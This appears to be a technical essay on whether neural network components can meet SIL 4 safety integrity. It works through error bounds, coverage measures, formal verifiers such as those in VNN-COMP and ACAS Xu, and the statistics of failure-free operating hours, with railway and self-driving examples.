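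There is no general error bound because pictures alone don't reveal whether the right answers have changed. Suppose a railway used to let trains run over loose sheeting, but now wants them to stop because sheeting has damaged an axle. The pictures are the same as before, so the measured divergence is zero, but the old answer is now wrong. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) demonstrates this in an experiment where a measure of input change was exactly zero although the labelling rule had changed. Its complete certificates apply to small collections of candidate functions, and it describes its tests on image networks as diagnostics, not certificates.

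*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the related criticism that some earlier bounds include a term for changes in the labelling rule that nobody can estimate from data. It aims to provide a more general bound that can be estimated. However, data about a changed rule must include some correct answers under the new rule, and there are none for an unforeseen obstacle.

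Aaronson and colleagues instead assume that only a few features of the input matter. If the correct answer and the learned function each depend on at most k of n features, the number of examples required grows in proportion to k log n. Adding irrelevant features therefore increases this number slowly. For the same k, going from a thousand features to six million multiplies it by only 2.3. The guarantee holds for any new conditions in which the relevant features are distributed as before, however much everything else changes. It would cover the cats and dogs with a yellow pixel, provided that the learned function ignores the pixel.

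It would not cover the tree, because the features that matter for finding a fallen tree presumably include its outline and bark texture, and the sheeting changes both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says the purpose of such theory is to make assumptions explicit, not to promise extrapolation to arbitrary distributions. It warns that the most common mistake is to name a type of change without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

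### A bound from smoothness

For a single input, engineers can get an error bound by assuming that neither the network nor the correct answer changes too quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. Let the network f have constant L and the correct function g have constant K. Take a new input x at distance d from a training example xᵢ, on which the network's error is at most ε. Going from x to the example and back gives

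|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)| ≤ Ld + ε + Kd

so the error is at most ε + (L + K)d.

For the braking network, L is 33.3 m per m/s. The correct curve is steepest at the highest speed, so K is 44.4 if the train never exceeds 160 km/h. That speed is 11.1 m/s from the nearest example, which the network fits exactly, so the bound is (33.3 + 44.4) × 11.1 ≈ 864 m. The bound is valid but 14 times the actual error of 62 m. A train that added 864 m to the network's answer would start braking 1,790 m before the obstacle, nearly twice the necessary distance.

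The value of K came from the braking law. With only the examples up to 120 km/h, engineers could not rule out that the brakes fade at higher speeds and the curve becomes much steeper. L is a property of the network, and software can calculate a safe value for some networks, but no analysis of the network can reveal K.

For the obstacle detector, K depends on how close together two pictures with opposite answers can be. Suppose each of the six million numbers in a picture lies between 0 and 1. A person some way ahead covers 10 by 30 pixels, or 900 numbers, and changes each by 0.2 compared with the empty track. The distance between the two pictures, calculated in the usual way as the square root of the summed squares, is

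√(900 × 0.2²) = 6

The correct answer changes from 0 to 1 over this distance, so K is at least 1/6. Now suppose a cloud passes and every number in the picture changes by 0.05. The distance is

√(6,000,000 × 0.05²) ≈ 122

By this measure, a passing cloud changes the picture 20 times as much as a person on the track does. If the network gives both pictures of the track exactly the right score, L is also at least 1/6, and the bound for the cloudy picture is at least 122 × (1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 41. The error cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. For the bound to guarantee a score on the correct side of 0.5, the new picture would have to be within 1.5 of an example. A uniform change in brightness of about a sixth of one step on the usual 256-step scale moves a picture that far.

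More examples would reduce the distance d, but the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rocha and colleagues calculate that a ReLU network needs on the order of ε^(−n/2) straight pieces to follow a curved function of n inputs to within ε. For an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 10 pieces for one input, 10¹² for the dozen or so variables in an operational design domain, and a number with six million digits for six million inputs.

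*Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) gives a more general guarantee but has the same difficulty. It proves that some ReLU network approximates a given function and is at least as smooth as that function, and it bounds how fast the network's error grows outside the training range. For 12 inputs at a similar resolution, the network in the proof can have layers of up to about 10¹⁴ units. The bound also depends on how smooth the correct function is, which is again unknown for perception.

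Pixel distance exaggerates the problem, since real scenes make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, and networks handle passing clouds far better than this bound implies. Engineers could instead measure distance in the network's internal representation, where two pictures of the same scene in different light may be close together. But that representation is learned from the same training data, so it may place the tree in plastic sheeting close to pictures of clear track. K would then be enormous, because nearly identical representations would require opposite answers.

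### Dietterich's proposal and finding 3-8

Dietterich proposes a check that uses examples on both sides of a new input. Take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and consider every point on the line between them. The check finds the largest difference between the network's output and a straight line joining its outputs at the two ends:

max over α from 0 to 1 of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

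If the result is small, the network has no unexpected spikes or dips between the two examples. Dietterich points to an existing method for calculating this result, but warns that the method may not scale. If the check fails, developers collect more examples.

For the braking network, this bound is much tighter than the Lipschitz bound. Between examples at 100 and 120 km/h, the correct curve is never more than 3.9 m from the straight line joining them. If the check proves that the network stays within 1 m of that line, and the network is exact at both ends, its error is at most 4.9 m, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 185 m at 110 km/h.

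The check covers only the network, and the 3.9 m comes from the braking law, so engineers still need to know how far the correct answer can depart from a straight line. The method also does not apply at 160 km/h, which is not between any two examples.

Both limits are more serious for pictures. The midpoint between a picture of empty track and one with a cow is a picture of a half-transparent cow, which no camera on the train will ever record and which has no obvious correct answer. The tree in its sheeting is not a blend of two neighbouring training pictures, so the check would never cover it.

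The National Academies committee also regards safety as dependent on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get an answer between theirs. The assumption is needed because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, so the examples are never a complete specification. The committee says this kind of interpolation is inherently difficult for some learning methods.

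The committee concludes in finding 3-8 that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards", because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight and nobody can be sure they will perform equally reliably wherever they operate. It wants developers to redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain. It suggests dividing the domain into scenarios, such as crossing a junction in the rain, and collecting enough data to reach a set accuracy in each.

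Such a division would stop a network from doing badly in rare scenarios to improve its average. But a figure for "fallen tree, wet morning" is still an average over the fallen trees in the test data, and the tree in plastic sheeting belongs to that scenario too. In finding 3-7, the committee acknowledges a related gap, which is that developers cannot check before deployment whether their data vary in all the important ways that new inputs will.

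### Do larger training sets solve the problem?

Larger training sets reduce the problem partly by making the fit more accurate within the range of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained small ReLU networks of fixed size on x² and increased the number of examples from 5 to 150. The largest improvement came from better placement of the bends, and the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

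New data that cover new conditions also extend the range. When engineers add examples up to 160 km/h to the braking network's training set, the error at 160 km/h disappears, and the shortfall at 200 km/h drops from 247 m to 62 m. The network has the same weakness, but it now starts 40 km/h higher. A million more examples below 120 km/h would not have reduced the error at either speed.

Experiments with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, give a similar result. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports training them on simple regression problems with numbers drawn from ranges of different widths. Models trained on numbers from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10 stayed accurate much further out than models trained on −1 to 1. Models trained on −100 to 100 made large errors even inside the training range, which the paper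 attributes partly to the numbers' much larger scale. It concludes that training on a wider range can let a model stay accurate further out but does not by itself eliminate the loss of accuracy.

Very large training sets have greatly improved image recognition. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that models trained on pictures from across the web score so highly on older tests of unfamiliar images that the tests no longer distinguish one model from another. It is unclear whether the models now handle unfamiliar images better or met the test distortions during training. Li and colleagues therefore designed six new kinds of distortion. These were difficult for the models of the time, but the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers.

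The models' scores are averages over six distortions that the researchers chose, so they don't bound the error on any other distortion. The scores may encourage a railway that wants a detector as good as a driver's eyes, but nobody claims SIL 4 for a driver's eyesight, which has no error bound either.

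## Can coverage measures or formal proof supply the bound?

For a conventional program, assessors accept requirements traced to the code, code reviews and tests for every requirement instead of an error bound. They also look at structural coverage, which measures how much of the code those tests executed. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program does something nobody asked for.

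Measures of structural coverage vary in strictness. Statement coverage is the share of statements the tests executed. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 recommends MC/DC most strongly at SIL 4. For the turbine's trip module, tests at 1,000 and 5,000 rpm cover both outcomes of the comparison speed ≥ 3,300.

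### Why this evidence fails for a network

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares trained networks with DO-178C, the aviation software standard, and identifies three problems. Thomas and Conrad describe the same problems for railways, where the corresponding standard is EN 50716.

Nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements. Reviewers also cannot verify that the network is accurate and consistent by reading its parameters, and tests on data can replace only part of this review.

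The problem with code coverage is that almost any test executes all of a network's code. In simplified form, that code is a short loop that multiplies each unit's inputs by parameters, adds up the results and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The loop's only decision is whether the sum is negative. In a network with thousands of units, practically any picture makes some sums negative and others positive, so one picture executes every statement and both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, the same picture also achieves full MC/DC. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". A picture of empty track would probably do the same for a network with random parameters, because training changes the parameters but not the code.

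Neuron coverage, one of the coverage measures researchers have proposed for neural networks, is the share of units that at least one test activates. It is harder to satisfy than code coverage, but it counts units one at a time, while a network's output depends on which units are active together. A small network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active units. A few pictures might activate every unit and still leave nearly all the combinations untested. Thomas and Conrad report that no structural coverage measure for networks has found general acceptance.

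As a partial repair, Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small "micro-ODDs". Developers would specify the required behaviour in each one, test it there, and use explanation methods to find the parts of the network that produce it. This would restore some traceability between requirements and tests. They expect the result to be comparable to "basic integrity", the railway category below SIL 1, or perhaps to reach a first safety integrity level.

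In aviation, Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet every objective of DO-178C, but only at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure still affects safety. They treat the trained network as a detailed design requirement that programmers turn into code. Unlike Levels A to C, Level D has no objectives for detailed requirements, so the traceability and review problems don't arise. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) builds on this work and is also limited to Level D.

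DO-178C also allows developers to treat a network's parameters as a data file, like a configuration table. They must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues considered this impossible for large networks, but researchers have developed software that can do much of this verification for small ones.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is software that analyses the trained network itself. An engineer chooses a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. The verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

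For example, a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. Its two units calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. The verifier passes the range of x through the first layer. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. It adds these ranges and concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.
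3. It splits the input range at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, and again y is at most 1.
4. Both cases satisfy the property, and together they cover every input, so the proof is complete.

If the engineer had asked for y ≤ 0.8, the verifier would have found the counterexample x = 1, where y is 1.

The first bound was too loose because the verifier treated the two units as independent, when both depend on the same x and cannot both be large at once. The best current tools account for this dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Here the first unit is never above (x + 1)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding these two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, with no need to split.

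Larger networks usually need splits as well, and each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in theory need 2³⁰⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Such networks can encode logic puzzles in which many conditions on true-or-false variables must all hold. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve all these puzzles quickly, which no known method does. This limit applies to the worst case, but over a small enough range of inputs, most units are either always active or always inactive, and the verifier has to split only the rest.

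### What verifiers can settle

Developers of verifiers have held an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The results varied with the kind of problem:

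| Problem | Inputs to the network | What each problem covers | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers combined with equations of motion | 2 to 6 | Every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | Changes around a test case, or set ranges | 62 of 62 |
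| Photos in 100 categories | 3,072 | Slight changes to one photo | 160 of 200 |
| Photos, with networks trained to be easier to verify | 3,072 or more | Slight changes to one photo | 38 of 60 |

The researchers who proposed the two sets of photo problems deliberately favoured hard cases, so verifiers would settle a larger share of ordinary ones.

Verifiers also made mistakes in the competition. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN returned one. The organisers include artificial networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers to catch such errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) also reports counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently.

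For a SIL 4 function, either kind of error could turn a proof into a false assurance. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter property than they need. To guard against mistakes in the verifier, they could require it to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Research on such proofs is growing, but in 2026 the competition's organisers still described requiring them as a longer-term goal.

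### Functions with few inputs

Proof is most useful when a function has few inputs, each with physical limits, and engineers know the right answer. The braking network from the previous section meets all three conditions. Its only input is the train's speed, and the correct braking distance is v²/2a. Its training examples only went up to 120 km/h, and at 160 km/h it underestimated the distance by 62 m.

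Suppose engineers try to prove that the answer is never more than 5 m short at any speed from 0 to 160 km/h. The network's graph is a chain of straight pieces, and the correct curve bends upwards, so the shortfall on each piece is greatest at one end. The engineers can therefore bound the shortfall at every speed by calculating it only where the pieces meet and at 0 and 160 km/h.

The attempted proof fails and gives 160 km/h as a counterexample. Tests up to 120 km/h would have missed this. Further analysis shows that the shortfall passes 5 m at about 131 km/h. The engineers can now divide all possible readings into three classes:

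- Up to 131 km/h, the answer is at most 5 m short.
- From 131 to 160 km/h, it is at most 62 m short.
- If the reading is missing, negative or above 160 km/h, a conventional check ignores the network and applies the brakes.

These classes cover every case, and the engineers know what happens in each, so the FMEA has a closed list again. The engineers can retrain the network with examples up to 160 km/h and repeat the proof, or add 62 m to every answer in the second class. The proof also covers speeds absent from the training data, so they are no longer a special problem.

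The proof is useful only if the formula for the correct distance is accurate, and that formula assumes that the train slows at 1 m/s². If wet leaves on the rails halve that deceleration, a train at 160 km/h needs 1,975 m to stop instead of 988 m, so it would not stop in time even though the proof is still valid.

Engineers who already know the formula have little reason to use a network for it. Sometimes, though, the right answers exist but take up too much space. An early version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn, looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it, and these needed less than 3 megabytes.

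Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It calculates a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

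Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

A counterexample shows that the network violates a property, but it is also useful for hazard analysis. Some verifiers, such as NNV from Vanderbilt University, can then calculate the complete set of inputs that violate the property. Engineers can enter that set in the FMEA as a failure mode with known conditions, and a conventional check can intercept those inputs.

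### Proving properties of the whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single advisory, so proving all ten does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. That depends on a long sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. To prove collision avoidance, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the network's next input.

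In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to check whether any safe starting point could lead to one. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once and the other aircraft flew straight. They still found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would collide.

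This result supports formal analysis, because the analysis exposed a failure that checks on single advisories had missed. In fault tree terms, though, the top event was the hazardous event itself, not "the network gives forbidden advice", so a list of proved properties is not a safety argument until somebody shows that together they prevent the hazardous event.

Verifiers can now check some closed-loop systems directly. One set of competition problems combines a controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into a single network. The verifier must determine whether a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one. The best tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These systems have at most six state variables, and their networks have only a few thousand parameters.

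Properties can also be useful when engineers know only part of the right answer. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from several hundred sensor values. Nobody has a formula for the correct number of hours, but engineers can require the estimate to change in the expected direction when certain readings change. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems in this set. Proving such a property rules out estimates that move in the wrong direction when those readings change, but it does not bound the error, since an estimate could move in the right direction and still be far too high.

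### Pictures

For the obstacle detector, engineers would like to prove this:

for every picture x that shows an obstacle on the track, f(x) = "obstacle"

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the set of pictures, and nobody has one. The National Academies committee raises the same difficulty when it asks how anyone would specify that an image contains a car.

Researchers therefore prove a more limited property, called local robustness. They start with a picture x₀ that a person has labelled, and prove that the network gives the correct label for every picture x in which each colour value differs from x₀ by at most ε:

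|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The person's label takes the place of the missing specification. This is reasonable because a change too small to notice will not remove a person from the track. That reasoning does not hold for larger changes, so the proof covers only a small neighbourhood of each labelled picture.

Even this is difficult to prove. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained specifically to be provable. One network recognised 83.5 per cent of small test photos in ten categories. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, recognised 57.2 per cent of the photos, and its answer was proved to stay correct under those changes for 35.5 per cent.

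The passing cloud in the previous section changed every value by 0.05, or about 13 steps, so a picture of the track under that cloud lies outside even the larger of these neighbourhoods. It would need its own label and its own proof.

Changes in the camera's position are just as restricted. One set of competition problems tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. At 80 km/h, the train travels that far in less than half a microsecond, and it covers 2.2 m between pictures.

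Larger neighbourhoods and faster verifiers would help against dirt on the lens, sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but not with the tree in plastic sheeting, because no labelled picture resembles it. The railway could run a verifier on board and apply it to each new picture. But if the detector wrongly reported clear track when the tree was there, the verifier might only prove that the detector would give the same wrong answer for every picture within 8 steps of that one.

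Some researchers avoid small neighbourhoods by using a second network that generates pictures. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four inputs that control the surroundings. The verifier analyses the generator together with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network therefore has only five inputs, and the distance supplied to the generator is also the correct answer. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, with eight proofs and 12 counterexamples.

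This turns a problem about thousands of pixels into one about five numbers, and it covers changes that would be large if measured pixel by pixel. The proof holds only for pictures the generator can produce. If none of the generator's training pictures shows a tree in sheeting, it will probably never produce one. Engineers would need to show that the generator covers everything the camera could see on the line, which is the original problem in another form.

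### Does AI-written proof change this?

AI systems became much better at writing software and machine-checked proofs in 2026. For example, Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University created a verifier called vibecheck in two months by instructing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while other teams in the competition have developed their verifiers over many years. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems in the main track with no wrong answers on record.

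For functions with few inputs, this progress removes much of the practical difficulty. If AI can write a verifier in two months, an assessor can have several written separately and compare their results. AI could also write proofs for a small, trusted program to check, so nobody would need to trust the AI. Ladkin points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, but a network like those in ACAS Xu no longer has to be in that category.

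For the obstacle detector, the hard part is stating what to prove. An AI system could write a formal definition of "a picture that shows an obstacle", but somebody would have to check that the definition fits real obstacles. If the definition is a trained network, the proof shows only that the detector agrees with that network.

Engineers could instead define the set of pictures through physics. If the detector must report any solid object more than 30 cm high, for example, the set would contain every picture a camera could take of such an object. This needs a mathematical model of light, weather, lenses and surfaces. AI might make such a model much cheaper to build, and a verifier could in principle use it to cover objects that nobody had photographed.

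The engineers would then have to decide which surfaces to include in the model. If they include only familiar materials such as bark, skin and metal, the proof does not cover the sheeting. If they include every possible surface, the model contains an object that looks exactly like empty track from the camera's position. No detector that relies on that picture alone could report this object and still let the train run on empty track, so the property would be false. A provable requirement therefore has to exclude some objects, and the engineers would need evidence from the railway itself that those objects are rare enough for SIL 4.

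## Can testing or operating experience show a SIL 4 failure rate?

Operating experience can provide evidence about objects that nobody has thought of, because they appear on a real line at their actual frequency. Lists of causes, test databases and formal models lack this advantage. However, the amount of experience SIL 4 requires makes this evidence difficult to obtain.

### Three divided by the hours

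Suppose a function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), so an unsafe function can get through a short trial by luck. Engineers therefore look for the rate at which that luck would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3/T. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run of this length would occur less than one time in 20. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours.

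| SIL | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |

If a test of length T produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/T at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/T at 99 per cent. A single failure raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/T, so the test has to run more than 50 per cent longer to show the same rate.

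This argument is older than the current interest in neural networks and applies to all software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a common aviation target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

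Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could reach the target sooner by repairing each fault as they found it. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its faults were removed. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Developers who retrain a network after each failure face the same problem, because they wait longer for the next failure as the network improves.

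In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded that testing, reliability growth, redundancy and good engineering practice, even in combination, often fell several orders of magnitude short of what some applications required. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), they still considered this valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was now in doubt whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test system could tell a right answer from a wrong one. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

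Functions that rarely have to act are easier to test, because engineers can create the demands. In low-demand mode, SIL 4 allows fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, so 30,000 demands without a failure are enough. For a trip module that acts less than once a year, a rig that simulated one overspeed a minute would finish the test in three weeks. A railway could also stage 30,000 obstacles in front of its detector, but engineers would have to choose the obstacles, and the result would hold only for that selection, as with the coupon collector's test.

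### Adding up a fleet's hours

A railway with 10,000 identical trains would accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in 3.4 years. This calculation assumes that an hour on one train is equivalent to an hour on any other.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, show how failure-free hours can mislead, using the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If the program starts on 1 March 2016, it runs correctly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. If 10,000 trains ran it over the same period, they would build up 3.5 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, enough to support a SIL 4 claim, but none of those hours would fall on a leap day. All 10,000 copies would then fail on the same morning.

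For an obstacle detector, storms, harvests and new kinds of packaging could be the equivalent of the leap day. A large fleet passes through many places in a short time, so its operating experience covers objects that differ from place to place much better than anything that changes over the years.

### The proven-in-use route

IEC 61508 has a route called "proven in use" for software that already has a long operating history. In the 2010 edition, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, the statistics in Annex D of Part 7 call for 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours at SIL 4, or 340,000 years on one unit. This is ten times the figure from the 3/T rule because the annex uses the lower end of the SIL 4 range, 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, the chip maker Analog Devices suggests that the annex may use the lower end because a single element should use only a tenth of the failures allowed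 to the whole safety function.

Braband and Schäbe considered this approach for AI, using the smaller figure of 3 × 10⁸ hours. They found that even that many hours would be hard to accumulate in practice and concluded that assessors would have to analyse the model itself.

The hours count only under strict conditions, which Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out:

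- The future inputs must have the same distribution as the past ones.
- The outcome of each run must not depend on earlier runs.
- Somebody must have detected and recorded every failure.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings may have influenced the results.

Daniels and Tudor add that the count restarts after any failure, and after any software change unless the developers can justify keeping the old data.

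A fixed network that judges each picture separately meets the second condition better than most software does, because it keeps no memory of earlier pictures. The first condition is much harder to meet. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) insist that the distributions must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, which never appears in the supplier's operating records. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

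The fourth condition can also fail unnoticed. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

It is also difficult to record every failure of the obstacle detector, because nobody notices when it misses a cardboard box. If staff notice only a fraction d of its misses, T hours with no recorded miss support an upper limit of 3/(dT) on the failure rate instead of 3/T. An operator who notices one miss in ten therefore needs ten times as many hours to support the same limit.

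The kind of failure matters as well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. An invented log of 50,000 of its decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, which a coarser log would record only as four failures. The paper shows that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data even when they try to use it cautiously. Even a detailed log requires judgement, because after a car has braked, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

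Engineers doubted proven-in-use arguments long before anyone proposed them for neural networks. A mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reports that most participants in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on learned components, notes that the car standard ISO 26262 recognises proven-in-use arguments but does not prescribe how to construct them for components whose performance depends on context and changes over time.

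The third edition of IEC 61508 revises Annex D. According to Genorma's standards catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the annex has new wording, explanations and examples, and voting on the final proof closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Clearer conditions should reduce misuse, but the 3/T rule will still require the same number of hours.

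### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/T rule doesn't use what engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian inference does. It expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution for rates as low as SIL 4 requires.

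Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the least favourable one. For a failure-free record, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to demonstrate. The confidence after T hours is then

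C = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths in self-driving cars, counting miles instead of hours. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the classical rule, self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are as safe as those drivers. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident before the test that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who was 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

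The same formula can be applied to SIL 4, with p at 10⁻⁸ per hour and ε at 10⁻¹⁰:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in SIL 4 | On one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 8,600 years |
| 50% | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |
| 10% | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 59,000 years |

Even a strong prior belief only shortens the test to a quarter of its length, and the assessor has to justify that belief. The assessor must be 90 per cent confident, before the test, that the function fails less than once in a million years (a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour).

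A good development process can make it credible that conventional protection software has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that nobody can expect this of the software in self-driving cars, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems without learned parts, which engineers can verify in the usual way. A learned function without such a subsystem has no comparable source of confidence.

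Aviation has a practical way to start with little evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifiers need only enough confidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, rather than for the type's whole service life. Each period without failures then supports the next, with a larger fleet. The argument also assumes a good chance from the start that the software is free of faults. A railway could introduce a learned detector in similar stages, limiting how many people are at risk while evidence accumulates, but the early passengers would travel without evidence that it meets SIL 4.

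### Waymo's 270 million miles

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest record of driving without a person at the wheel. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 13.5 million hours, or about 1,500 years. If no relevant failure had occurred in that time, the 95 per cent upper limit would be

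3 / (13.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is in the SIL 2 range. Showing SIL 4 would take 6 billion miles, 22 times as many.

Crashes did occur, so the limit is higher for any failure that contributed to them. The software also changed, since developers normally update self-driving cars while they collect miles. If one version drove a tenth of the total without a failure, its record would support a limit of only about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. All these figures are also for the complete car, including its several kinds of sensor and its fallback systems, rather than any one network in it.

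The same record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo found 82 per cent fewer. Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but a SIL 4 failure should be so rare that 13.5 million hours would probably contain none.

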